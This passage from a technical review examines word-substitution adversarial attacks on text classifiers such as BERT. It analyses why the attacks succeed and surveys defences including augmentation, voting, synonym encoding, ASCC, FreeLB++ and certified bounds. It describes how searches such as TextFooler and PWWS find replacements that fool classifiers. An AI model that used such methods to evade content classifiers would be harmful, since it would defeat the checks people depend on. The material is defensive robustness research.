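to a running total and predicts the label that the total favours. On Yelp, this classifier's accuracy was 88.0% on the original reviews, 86.8% after random replacements and 44.5% after replacements chosen by a search. The attack changed about 10% of the words on average, and people classified the altered texts about as well as the originals. The weakness therefore doesn't require a deep network.

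Texts altered to fool one classifier fool others trained on the same data less often, so cues in the training data are probably not the whole explanation. Reviews altered to fool naive Bayes reduced a recurrent network's accuracy from 94.7% to 80.8%, while attacking that network directly reduced it to 33.2%.

Hauser and colleagues looked for cues in the word replacements used to attack BERT. For each word, they found the label under which it was most common, as a share of all words in texts with that label. They then counted how often that was the attacked text's true label.

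| Dataset | Attack | Original word commonest under true label | Replacement commonest under true label | Median training count, original | Median training count, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 67.3% | 24.6% | 736 | 18 |
| AG News | PWWS | 60.0% | 16.1% | 889 | 24 |
| AG News | BERT-ATTACK | 65.9% | 22.9% | 585 | 344 |
| AG News | BAE | 52.7% | 9.3% | 617 | 4 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 72.8% | 44.6% | 4,240 | 19 |
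| Yelp | PWWS | 74.6% | 33.8% | 5,715 | 13 |
| Yelp | BERT-ATTACK | 75.3% | 35.6% | 4,521 | 3,398 |
| Yelp | BAE | 76.0% | 41.9% | 4,601 | 44 |

AG News has four labels, so a word unrelated to any of them would be most common under the true label about 25% of the time. TextFooler's replacements are most common under the true label at about this rate, so on AG News the attack seems to work mainly by removing words associated with the true label rather than by adding words associated with a wrong one. On Yelp, where chance is 50%, all four attacks' replacements lean towards the wrong label. BERT-ATTACK's replacements on Yelp are nearly as frequent as the original words, but the shift in cues is as large as for the other attacks, so cues can change without a large fall in word frequency.

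These figures don't show that the cues were accidental. "Terrible" is more common in negative reviews because it is a negative word, and a classifier should rely on it. The table also covers every replacement, including the many that people rejected. Replacing a favourable word with an unfavourable one would produce the same pattern, and the classifier should respond to that change.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) deliberately created spurious cues by filtering Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on these reviews. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture", and afterwards they included "baffled", "flawed" and "disappointing".

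To measure how fine-tuning changed a word's neighbours, the researchers took the 100 nearest before and after, ran both sets through a classifier trained on unfiltered reviews, and compared the predicted probabilities. The average change, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 67.4 for "movie" and 0.03 for "film". When they fine-tuned on unfiltered reviews instead, the change for "movie" was 0.09. A cue in the training data can make a classifier represent two words differently even though most people would use them interchangeably, so a gap between words in its representation may be the result of a cue.

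The same method can test substitutions. A tester would keep a word's training count fixed, change how often it appears under each label, and retrain. If replacing "film" with "movie" changes the classifier's prediction only when the word appears more often under one label, the word's association with that label is responsible.

### Shifts that add up

Several replacements can change a label even if each has only a small effect. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 95% probability of being positive. Its log-odds, the logarithm of the positive probability divided by the negative one, are then about 3. If every replacement lowers the log-odds by 0.4, the first reduces the probability only to 93%, but the eighth brings it down to 45% and changes the label. Some random replacements would raise the log-odds and others would lower them, so their effects would partly cancel out, while a search keeps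 the ones that move the classifier towards the wrong label. This would help explain why random replacements did so little harm in the experiments above.

But many successful attacks need only one replacement. Xu and colleagues attacked BERT and measured how many of the altered texts differed from the original in a single word. On AG News, the share was 17% for TextFooler and 36% for BAE. On the shorter Rotten Tomatoes texts, it was 49% and 67%. One word may have been enough even more often than this, because a greedy search may replace several words before it reaches one that could have changed the label by itself.

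They then measured how vulnerable a classifier is to single words. For a word w, κ(w) is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces some one word in the text. The classifier's robustness, ρ, is the share of all text-word pairs for which no position works, so

ρ = 1 − (average of κ over the vocabulary)

If a vocabulary had only two words, and one could change three out of four texts while the other could change one out of four, their κ values would be 0.75 and 0.25, and ρ would be 0.5.

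Calculating these values exactly for BERT took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for Rotten Tomatoes. ρ was 90.9% for AG News and 83.8% for Rotten Tomatoes. On AG News, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each change the label of at least 6.5% of the texts, and the most powerful 0.1% could each change the label of at least 38.7%. On Rotten Tomatoes, the corresponding minimums were 12.4% and 49.4%.

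These figures exaggerate how vulnerable classifiers are to synonym substitution, because κ allows any word to replace any other. In "a charming film", replacing "charming" with "wooden" removes the only evidence that the review is positive, so a classifier that changed its answer would be right. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have a ρ below 100%.

Xu and colleagues' attack is better evidence, because people checked its results. The attack tries the 50 words with the highest κ at every position, then chooses a version that changes the classifier's label and scores well on sentence similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of Rotten Tomatoes texts, and people gave 87% and 93% of the altered texts their original label. That is about 72 and 87 real errors per 100 correctly classified texts, each from one changed word. The classifier can therefore fail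 without accumulation. Accumulation may still be necessary for many failures on synonyms, since the replacement word in this attack need not be a synonym.

A tester can check whether shifts added up by making each replacement in a text separately and recording the change in log-odds. If one replacement by itself changes the label, accumulation isn't needed to explain the failure. If none does, but the separate changes add up to roughly the change from making all the replacements together, the shifts accumulated. If the combined change is much larger than the sum, the replacements interact, perhaps because the classifier processes a phrase differently once two of its words have changed.

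### Distances inside the classifier

The remaining explanation is that the classifier's embeddings are very different for two words that people treat as interchangeable. Yang, Wang and He (2022) attribute the whole weakness to this in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*. Their best evidence comes from changing only the word vectors. They took vectors trained to place listed synonyms close together, froze them, and trained the rest of each classifier in the ordinary way. The table shows the results on IMDB.

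| Classifier | Word vectors | Accuracy, original texts | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | GloVe | 89.3% | 0.9% |
| Convolutional | Synonyms pulled together | 87.3% | 79.9% |
| Recurrent | GloVe | 89.4% | 1.9% |
| Recurrent | Synonyms pulled together | 87.8% | 80.7% |
| BERT | Original BERT vectors | 92.5% | 22.0% |
| BERT | Synonyms pulled together | 90.3% | 79.7% |

The distances between word vectors evidently have a large effect on whether attacks succeed. Vectors trained with the convolutional network also protected the recurrent network, which had 80.2% accuracy under the PWWS attack, so the benefit comes at least partly from the vectors themselves.

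But a repair that works doesn't necessarily identify the cause. In Yang and colleagues' example, the average distance between "substantial" and one group of its synonyms after the repair was 0.0004, compared with 6.69 for a group of unrelated words. The synonyms are then practically identical to the classifier, so swapping them can hardly change the label. This would also fix errors due to rarity or label cues, because a rare word would receive almost the same vector as a common one. The synonym lists also contain up to eight near neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings, which people did not approve. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a classifier treats listed words alike, but not that it had previously separated words that people consider interchangeable.

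Other evidence is less direct. Mozes and colleagues (2022) measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between replaced words and their replacements. For people's replacements, the average was 0.52 in successful attempts and 0.44 in failed ones. For TextFooler, the averages were 0.58 and 0.53 respectively, and for the genetic attack there was no difference. These distances come from counter-fitted embeddings, not from the RoBERTa classifier under attack. The differences could mean that larger changes in meaning are more likely to change the label, which would not be a fault in the classifier's representation.

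The failures of the attacker's filters are even weaker evidence about why the classifier fails. Chiang and Lee found failures in counter-fitted embeddings and sentence encoders, and a BERT classifier uses neither. BERT's own representation may have similar weaknesses, since it also learned from the contexts in which words occur, but that is an inference.

Explaining an error by a large distance in the classifier's last layer is circular. The classifier calculates its label from that layer's output, so the output must have changed if the label did. To explain the error, a tester has to measure distances earlier in the network, or before fine-tuning, and show that they predict which replacements will change the label.

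### A diagnostic experiment

The following design would separate the representation from the other causes.

1. **Collect approved replacements.** Have people judge single replacements in their sentences. Keep those that most judges accept and that leave the correct label unchanged, along with each one's average rating for closeness in meaning.

2. **Match frequency and label cue.** Pair each original word with a replacement that has a similar training count, and check the counts of the word pairs it forms with its neighbours. Measure the label cue as

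   c(w) = log( (n₁ + 1) / (N₁ + V) ) − log( (n₂ + 1) / (N₂ + V) )

   where n₁ is the number of times w occurs in training texts with the true label, n₂ is the number in all other training texts, N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of words in those two groups, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Keep pairs with nearly equal values of c. Set aside a second group of approved but unmatched replacements for comparison.

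3. **Make one replacement at a time.** This rules out accumulation. Choose the replacements without consulting the classifier and record the failures as well as the successes, because a search would favour whatever damaging features the matching had missed.

4. **Measure internal similarity.** Compare the word vectors at the input, then the contextual vectors at the changed position in early and middle layers, both before and after fine-tuning. Matching for frequency matters here too, because BERT's cosines run lower for frequent words.

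5. **Fit a regression.** If p is the probability that the label changes, fit

   log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b₁H + b₂I + b₃F + b₄C + b₅M

H is the human similarity rating and I is the internal similarity. F and C are the remaining differences in log frequency and label cue, and M is how confident the classifier was in the original label. The analysis should account for repeated texts and words, because trials that share them are not independent. It should also fit the same predictors to the change in log-odds, which every trial yields. If only 2% of the replacements change the label, 5,000 trials will yield only about 100 label changes.

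| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Labels change less often when internal similarity is higher, and human similarity adds nothing | The classifier's representation separates words that people treat alike, and this gap predicts its errors |
| Labels change less often when human similarity is higher, and internal similarity adds nothing | The errors follow small differences in meaning that the judges tolerated, so the replacements need a stricter check |
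| Both predict label changes | The representation contributes, but some of the replacements are also imperfect |
| Neither does, but labels still change | The cause lies elsewhere, such as in how later layers combine the words |
| Labels change far less often in the matched group than in the unmatched one | Rarity or label cues cause most of the errors, and F and C in the unmatched group can help to separate them |

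Even the first result would only be a correlation. To test whether the gap causes the errors, a tester could move the vectors of approved pairs closer together in small steps, leave other words alone, and see whether label changes become proportionally rarer. Chew and colleagues' result is a reason to repeat the measurements on the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the gap appears only after fine-tuning, it probably came from the labelled data, but if it was already there, it came from pre-training.

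If neither similarity predicts the errors, a tester would need other explanations. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) proposes that how well a model learns to identify a kind of change predicts how robust it is to that change. This explanation applies to whole kinds of change, so it would need adapting before it could explain why one synonym changes a label and another does not.

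No published study appears to have run the full experiment. The 2022 analysis by Mozes and colleagues comes closest, because it compares successful and failed attempts on texts whose sentiment people had checked. But it does not match the replacements for label cues or measure similarity inside the classifier, and the checkers judged the sentiment of whole reviews, not the meaning of each replacement.

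## Changing the training or the representation

Without that diagnosis, researchers have mostly tried a repair and checked whether attacks then succeed less often. A lower success rate does not show why the classifier resists the attacks. It may have learned that "terrible" and "horrific" mean nearly the same, or it may have learned to ignore changes it should react to, such as "baffling" in place of "riveting".

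The frequency-based detector leaves the classifier unchanged, but other defences change the training texts, the training procedure, the word vectors, or the language model the classifier is built on.

### Training on randomly altered texts

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training texts and gives them the original labels. Hauser and colleagues do this for each batch of texts.

1. Use the classifier's gradients to find the 40% of words that most affect its output, leaving out function words.
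2. For each of these words, list every word with a cosine above 0.5 in counter-fitted embeddings.
3. Pick one at random, favouring less similar words because attacks tend to use those.
4. Train on the original batch and the altered batch together.

The probability of picking candidate v to replace word w is

p(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / (sum of 1 − cos(w, u) over all candidates u)

If three candidates have cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their probabilities are 11%, 33% and 56%.

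This cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 84.99% to 52.37% on AG News and from 90.47% to 29.79% on Yelp. Accuracy on the original texts changed by less than 0.3 points on both datasets.

The gain fits the idea that rare words cause some of the errors, since a word like "galling" now appears in far more training texts. But most of the added replacements are probably bad. People accepted only about a quarter of TextFooler's replacements, which come from the same embedding, and random choice favours the more distant words. The altered copies keep their labels whatever the new words mean, so some must be mislabelled. Hauser and colleagues concede that a text with 40% of its words changed this way may not be a valid input, but they argue that the attacks are allowed the same freedom.

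### Why added attack texts sometimes do nothing

Morris and colleagues found no benefit from a similar idea. They ran TextFooler on the 9,595 training sentences of Rotten Tomatoes and got 7,382 altered texts that fooled BERT. Their stricter version of TextFooler produced 825. They added each set to the training data, trained five new models on each, and attacked again. The models were about as easy to fool as before. Results varied considerably between training runs and even between stages of the same run. Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement, but Morris and colleagues suspect that Jin's team trained one model of each kind and happened to get a good one.

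The two findings are compatible because the amount of training differed so much. Morris and colleagues added a fixed set of texts that had fooled the classifier before retraining, so the next attack could search for other weaknesses. Hauser and colleagues drew new replacements for each text on every pass, so twelve passes over the 120,000 AG News texts produced about 1.4 million altered copies. They also used TextFooler's embedding and word threshold, so the training covered much of the attack's vocabulary.

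Hauser and colleagues tried the fixed method too, with many more texts.

| Training | Success, AG News | Hours, AG News | Success, Yelp | Hours, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.5 |
| Fixed set of TextFooler texts added | 56.2% | 45 | 95.1% | 57 |
| Random replacements | 52.4% | 5.6 | 29.8% | 9.1 |
| New attacks throughout training | 34.5% | 160 | 59.5% | 108 |

The fixed set helped on AG News, where it had 103,026 texts, 14 times as many as Morris and colleagues had. The Yelp set didn't help, although it was larger, with 179,335 texts. Hauser and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are easier to attack, so the altered versions stay closer to the originals and the model learns less from them. They also stopped the last Yelp run before it converged. The table doesn't show how much results vary across training runs, so a gap as small as the one between 56.2%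 and 52.4% may be due to chance.

### Voting over altered copies

Hauser and colleagues' second step changes how the trained classifier chooses a label. It makes eight copies of each text and replaces a random 40% of the words in each copy, again leaving function words unchanged. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each label over the eight copies and chooses the label with the highest total. Together with augmentation, this cut TextFooler's success rate to 3.93% on AG News and 4.37% on Yelp. Accuracy on original AG News texts fell by about a point, to 93.84%. Without augmentation, it fell to 87.89%, because a classifier trained without augmentation is less accurate on texts with so many replaced words.

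Hauser and colleagues attacked the augmented classifier alone, with no access to the voting system, then gave the texts that had fooled it to the eight-copy vote. The 3.93% is therefore the share of texts for which an attack on the classifier also fooled the vote. An attack on the whole system might succeed on others.

TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which can leave the altered text barely past the classifier's decision boundary, so a small disturbance may be enough to restore the right answer. Hiding a random 5% of the tokens, without using synonyms, cut the attack's success rate on AG News from 52.37% to 14.11%. An attacker who could query the vote would keep replacing words until the vote changed. Hauser and colleagues list this as a limitation, although they expect the random replacements to make the search hard.

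Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, let the attacker query the defended model. Their defense swaps a random share of the words for synonyms during training and again before each prediction. Under the PWWS attack, a recurrent classifier with this defense had 82.2% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 26.3% after ordinary training. On unaltered reviews, the defense lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 87.0%.

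This is a better test, but the defended model can give different probabilities each time it classifies the same text. PWWS orders words by differences in probability, which the randomness can hide, and it doesn't repeat queries to average the randomness out. Some of the gain may therefore come from the randomness disrupting the search.

In their 2021 benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues measured how much this kind of effect can make a defence look stronger than it is. One method they tested, SAFER, classifies many randomly substituted copies of a text and can also give a guarantee. They attacked the whole system with TextFooler on AG News. BERT's accuracy under attack was 19.1% without a defence, 31.8% when they averaged the copies' scores, and 78.6% when they counted each copy's answer as one vote. Accuracy on original texts was 94.3% with both averaging and voting.

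The copies usually all vote for the same label, so replacing one word often leaves the vote count unchanged. TextFooler then measures no drop in probability and stops trying to replace that word. Li and colleagues recommend averaging the scores when testing a defence, because good attacks on voting systems were lacking. Another option is a label-only attack like that of Maheshwary and colleagues.

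### Training on the worst mixture of synonyms

Random replacements seldom include the most damaging combination. Adversarial training searches for it during training, and it usually searches among embeddings because gradients can guide the search there. The standard objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

x is a training text, y is its label and X is its table of word vectors. The shift δ changes those vectors, and ε limits its length. The classifier f has weights θ, and its loss L is high when it gives the correct label a low probability. The inner step searches for the shift that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that shift.

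The limit on δ allows equal movement in every direction, but a word's synonyms lie only in some directions. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) restrict the search to the region the synonyms span. Suppose "film" has the made-up vector (2, 1), "movie" has (4, 1) and "picture" has (3, 4). The region is then the triangle with these corners, which has an area of 3. The smallest upright box around the triangle has an area of 6. A circle centred on "film" that reaches "picture" has an area of about 31, most of it outside the triangle.

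Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners:

v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, with no negative weights and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point (2.8, 1.6). The program calculates the weights with a softmax over unrestricted numbers, so the point stays inside the triangle however gradient steps change those numbers.

A mixture of three words is not a word that an attacker could type. The method, called Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), therefore penalises weights that are spread out, using their entropy:

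H = −(w₁ log w₁ + w₂ log w₂ + w₃ log w₃)

With natural logarithms, the weights above have an entropy of 1.03. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, and a single word has 0. For each text, the inner search maximises

−log p(y | x) − α × (average entropy per word) + β × KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x̂))

where x̂ is the text with mixed vectors and KL measures how far the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The outer step trains both the classifier and the word vectors to make the result small. With a convolutional classifier on IMDB, raising α from 0 to 10 raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%, so keeping the mixtures close to real words matters.

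Dong and colleagues compared the three shapes on IMDB with a recurrent classifier.

| Search region in training | Accuracy, original texts | Accuracy, genetic attack | Accuracy, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball around each word | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box around the synonyms | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Region spanned by the synonyms (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

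The methods differ in more than shape, because the box comes from training that calculates bounds instead of searching for one bad point. With BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered accuracy on original reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), from 2020, also trains on mixtures of synonyms. According to Dong and colleagues, its starting weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. They argue that the later search can spread these weights out again because DNE has no penalty to keep them near a single word. At prediction time, DNE combines several randomly altered versions of the text.

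### One code for a group of synonyms

A more drastic repair gives synonyms the same code before they reach the classifier. The Synonym Encoding Method of Wang and colleagues goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least. For each word without a code, it finds up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted embeddings. If any neighbour already has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. The method then gives the word's code to any neighbours that lack one. After the whole dictionary is encoded, the classifier trains on encoded texts.

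If "terrible" and "horrific" share a code, swapping them does not change the classifier's input. On IMDB, giving synonyms the same code raised BERT's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 40.7% to 89.3%, while accuracy on the original reviews fell only from 92.3% to 89.5%. Training takes no longer than usual.

The classifier can no longer distinguish words that have been merged. If "good" and "great" share a code, a model that predicts star ratings loses a useful clue. Codes can also spread along a chain of neighbouring words. If "great" takes the code of "good", and "gargantuan" later takes the code of its neighbour "great", the classifier treats "a gargantuan mistake" the same as "a good mistake".

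Dong and colleagues tested the extreme version, which puts all words connected by such a chain into one group. No listed replacement could then change the classifier's prediction, so accuracy on IMDB was 71.3% both before and after an attack. Accuracy before the attack was about 17 points lower than with ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues address the concern about lost distinctions with a test on AG News. When they replaced 10% of the words with arbitrary ones, an ordinary convolutional classifier lost only 2.4% in accuracy. This is weak reassurance, because a story about football is still recognisable after random word replacements, while a review's rating may depend on one adjective.

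Better evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tried synonym encoding on Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. Accuracy on original texts fell by 2.0 to 2.9 points, depending on the classifier, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 points on IMDB, which has only two labels. Finer labels therefore did not make the loss much worse on average, but an average can hide serious errors on the few texts where the difference between merged words decides the label.

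### Pulling synonyms together

Yang and colleagues keep a separate vector for every word but train synonyms to lie close together. Their frozen vectors protected several classifiers in the experiment on distances inside the model. For each word, the training adds the loss

(average distance to its synonyms) − (average of min(d, α) over randomly chosen words) + α

where d is the distance to a random word. Suppose a word's two synonyms are 1 and 3 away, two random words are 4 and 10 away, and α is 6. The loss is 2 − (4 + 6)/2 + 6 = 3. It reaches zero when the synonyms coincide with the word and the random words are at least 6 away. Beyond that distance there is no further reward for pushing them off.

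Pushing words apart matters because some words have several senses. "Substantial" belongs to two groups of synonyms with different meanings, and synonym encoding has to put it in one group and separate it from the other. With the distance-based loss, the second group still ended up closer to "substantial" than unrelated words did, at a distance of 3.85 compared with 6.69. Accuracy on original texts was lowest when Yang and colleagues removed the pushing by setting α to zero.

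They compared the methods using BERT on IMDB, with an attacker who had up to eight synonyms per word.

| Training | Accuracy, original texts | Accuracy, PWWS | Minutes per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 16.6% | 11 |
| Synonym encoding | 89.9% | 72.3% | 11 |
| ASCC | 81.3% | 65.1% | 100 |
| Synonyms pulled together | 91.3% | 81.2% | 12 |

Synonym encoding does worse here than in its own paper, where the attack had only four synonyms per word. A defence that looks nearly perfect against a short list of synonyms can look much weaker against a longer one.

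The distance-based method needs one vector per whole word, but BERT splits rare words into pieces. Yang and colleagues therefore added words to its vocabulary, almost doubling it to 59,734 entries. Accuracy under attack was 64.7% when the vocabulary covered the 30,000 most frequent words in the data, and 81.2% when it covered 50,000. This suggests that attackers could still exploit rare words that had no vector of their own.

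### Rewarding any suitable synonym

Instead of repairing a finished model's vectors, researchers can change what a language model learns before anyone turns it into a classifier. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, start from a limitation of ordinary next-word training. In "this sticker can be placed here", it rewards only "placed", although "attached" or "put" would do as well. Their loss rewards any word in a set T* of contextual synonyms, which includes the original:

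L_concept = −log( sum of p(t | preceding words) over all t in T* )

Suppose the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.20, "attached" 0.15, "put" 0.10 and "positioned" 0.05. The ordinary loss is −log 0.20 = 1.61. The new loss is −log 0.50 = 0.69, and it would be the same if the text had contained "put". The training combines the two at nouns, verbs and adjectives:

L = (1 − λ) × L_ordinary + λ × L_concept

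To build each set, the program takes the model's 100 most likely next words. It then either keeps up to ten whose contextual embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with the original word's, or prompts an instruction-tuned version of the model to pick the synonyms. The first method may let antonyms through, as BAE's filters did. People spot-checked the sets.

The researchers gave nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters this extra training on about two million tokens. They included controls for several other explanations of any gain:

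- the original model, with no further training;
- ordinary next-word training on the same texts;
- random sets of words in place of the synonyms, in case any variation would help;
- ordinary training on copies of the texts with synonyms substituted, in case seeing the words was enough;
- ordinary training with extra weight on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the cosines between sentence embeddings with people's similarity ratings for sentence pairs in nine datasets. The concept-trained models' cosines correlated more strongly with the human ratings than those of any control, and the correlation rose steadily as λ increased from 0 to 1. With random sets, increasing λ lowered the correlation, so the gain seems to depend on the sets containing related words. Applying the new loss to one word per text worked about as well as applying it to all of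 them.

Zhang and colleagues did not test robustness to word substitution. Better agreement with human judgements of sentence similarity might help a classifier treat synonyms alike, but this is uncertain because their loss applies to the words the model predicts, whereas a substitution changes the words it reads. Later training can also remove the effect. When the researchers trained five versions of each model further on pairs of sentences with similar and contradictory meanings, the differences between versions on the embedding tests fell from as much as 30 points to less than 2. Fine-tuning a model to classify film reviews might do the same. To find out, a tester could turn the concept-trained models and the controls into classifiers and try the same human-approved replacements on each.

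### The 2021 benchmark

In most papers on these defences, the attack and the training use the same synonym list. Li and colleagues used different lists, taking the attacker's synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and the defender's from GloVe. They trained every model from BERT and set the same limits on each attack. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler for some of the methods.

| Training | AG News, original | AG News, attacked | IMDB, original | IMDB, attacked |
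|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Attack texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 90.4% | 28.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

ASCC and DNE lost much of their advantage when they did not have the attacker's list of substitute words. When Li and colleagues gave them that list, accuracy under attack on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC and from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE. Their original list overlapped a good deal with the attacker's, so a less similar one might have lowered accuracy further.

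FreeLB and FreeLB++ are forms of the adversarial training described above that use no synonym list and let the shift δ go in any direction. FreeLB keeps the shift within a very small limit ε. Li and colleagues' version, FreeLB++, removes that limit and takes more steps, each of fixed length a, so the shift after t steps is at most t × a long. Accuracy under attack on AG News was highest at about 30 steps. Accuracy on original texts also rose slightly, which did not happen with any of the list-based methods in the table.

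A five-year-old ranking of defences for BERT is mainly of historical interest. The effect of the synonym list is more likely to carry over to newer models, because any method that learns from a list can miss words outside it. The comparison by Yang and colleagues is a year newer but does not test this, since its attacks used the same synonym list as the training.

### Choosing a repair

The costs are easy to compare roughly, though the figures come from different experiments with BERT.

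| Repair | Change in accuracy on original texts | Extra computing | Synonym list in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacements | +0.3 points (AG News), −0.2 (Yelp) | About 17 times the total training time | Yes |
| Eight-copy vote, added to the above | −1.0 (AG News), −0.5 (Yelp) | Eight classifications per text | Yes |
| ASCC | −4.3 to −14.7 (IMDB) | About 9 times per pass | Yes |
| Synonym encoding | −2.5 to −2.8 (IMDB) | Almost none | Yes |
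| Synonyms pulled together | −1.1 (IMDB) | About 9% per pass | Yes |
| FreeLB++ | +0.6 (AG News), +1.1 (IMDB) | Up to 30 search steps per batch | No |

On these figures, FreeLB++ is a sensible first choice when the attacker's words are unknown. Pulling synonyms together takes less computation and suits a tester who has a good list. The quality of that list matters more than which list-based method is used, since all of them train the classifier to treat listed words alike whether or not they mean the same. A list that people have approved word by word would remove most of this problem, but judges approve replacements in particular sentences. Random replacement can use each word only where it fits, while synonym encoding gives a word the same code in every sentence.

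Neither accuracy on original texts nor accuracy under attack shows whether a classifier has stopped responding to real changes of meaning. A tester should therefore collect a second set of replacements that people say do change the label, such as "dull" to "delightful" in a short review, and check that the classifier still responds to them. Suppose each set has 200 replacements. Before the repair, the classifier wrongly changes its answer on 30 of the harmless replacements and correctly changes it on 180 of the label-changing ones. Afterwards, the figures are 10 and 150. The repair has removed 20 errors and added 30, but accuracy under attack would reflect only the 20 removed.

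The harmless replacements should include words from outside the training list. The simplest way is to set aside whole groups of approved synonyms before training, so that no close relative of a test word remains in the list. If the repaired classifier does well on listed words but no better than before on the others, it has memorised the list. The attack should also query the complete system as deployed, including any random replacement or voting, and repeat queries where the answers vary.

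## Proving that no listed substitution changes the label

Even a thorough attack on a repaired classifier tries only a tiny share of the possible texts. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight replacements for each word, which gave the median IMDB review 10^31 possible versions. A failed attack shows only that the versions it tried keep their label. A certificate is a proof that all of them do:

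f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

For a text x with correct label y, S(x) contains every text that the substitution sets can produce from x, including x itself. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which a program can prove that the classifier assigns the label y to every text in S(x).

A program can try every listed substitution in a very short text. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, give the example of "you 've seen them a million times" with up to three typing errors. If each wrong letter must be near the right one on the keyboard, there are 2,951 versions to check. Longer texts need a shortcut, and the usual shortcuts can fail to prove that a text is safe even when no listed substitution changes its label. The share of texts that withstand every listed substitution therefore lies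 between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### Interval bound propagation

Both of these 2019 papers use a shortcut called interval bound propagation. The program follows a range of values through the network, rather than the values for one text, and the range is wide enough to include every version of the text.

1. For each word, find the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the embeddings in its substitution set.
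2. At each layer, work out the lowest and highest value that each output could take. For a weighted sum, the highest value combines the top of the range wherever the weight is positive with the bottom wherever it is negative.
3. At the end, compare the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label still wins, no listed substitution can change the prediction.

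A linear classifier shows the last step most simply. Suppose it adds up a score for each word and a bias of 0.2, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. In a two-word text, the first word and its replacements score between 0.2 and 0.9, and the second word and its replacements score between −0.3 and 0.1. The lowest possible total is

0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1

The minimum total score for the first two words is 0.1, which is above zero, so the program can certify the positive label. Adding a third word with scores between −0.2 and 0.3 lowers the minimum to −0.1, and the program can no longer certify the label.

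These bounds are exact because each word contributes separately, so an attacker can choose the lowest-scoring option for each of the three words and reach −0.1. In this classifier, a text without a certificate always has a substitution that changes its label.

In a deep network, the bounds are usually too wide because the program doesn't track when two values depend on the same word. Suppose two units in one layer both copy the first word's score, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the program uses only the range of each copy, 0.2 to 0.9, so it gives the difference a range of −0.7 to 0.7. Later layers combine these ranges and widen them further. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gave no usable result for BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with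 the number of layers.

The first step can also lose precision, even in a linear classifier. The made-up vectors used earlier for "film" (2, 1), "movie" (4, 1) and "picture" (3, 4) have coordinates ranging from 2 to 4 and from 1 to 4. If the classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the three words score 1, 3 and −1, but the ranges allow a score of 2 − 4 = −2, which no listed word has. Jia and colleagues reduce this error by passing each word's vector through a trainable layer before they calculate the ranges, so that training can arrange synonyms to fit the ranges more closely. With this layer, their convolutional classifier reached 72.5% certified accuracy on their development reviews, whereas they could not get above 52.2% without it.

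### Training for certificates

An ordinary classifier gets almost no certificates this way, so both groups train the network to have narrow bounds. The loss in Jia and colleagues' version is

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss over all listed substitutions

Training starts with narrow ranges around the original words and gradually widens them to cover the full substitution sets. The table shows results for a convolutional classifier on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

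| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Four randomly altered copies of each text added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

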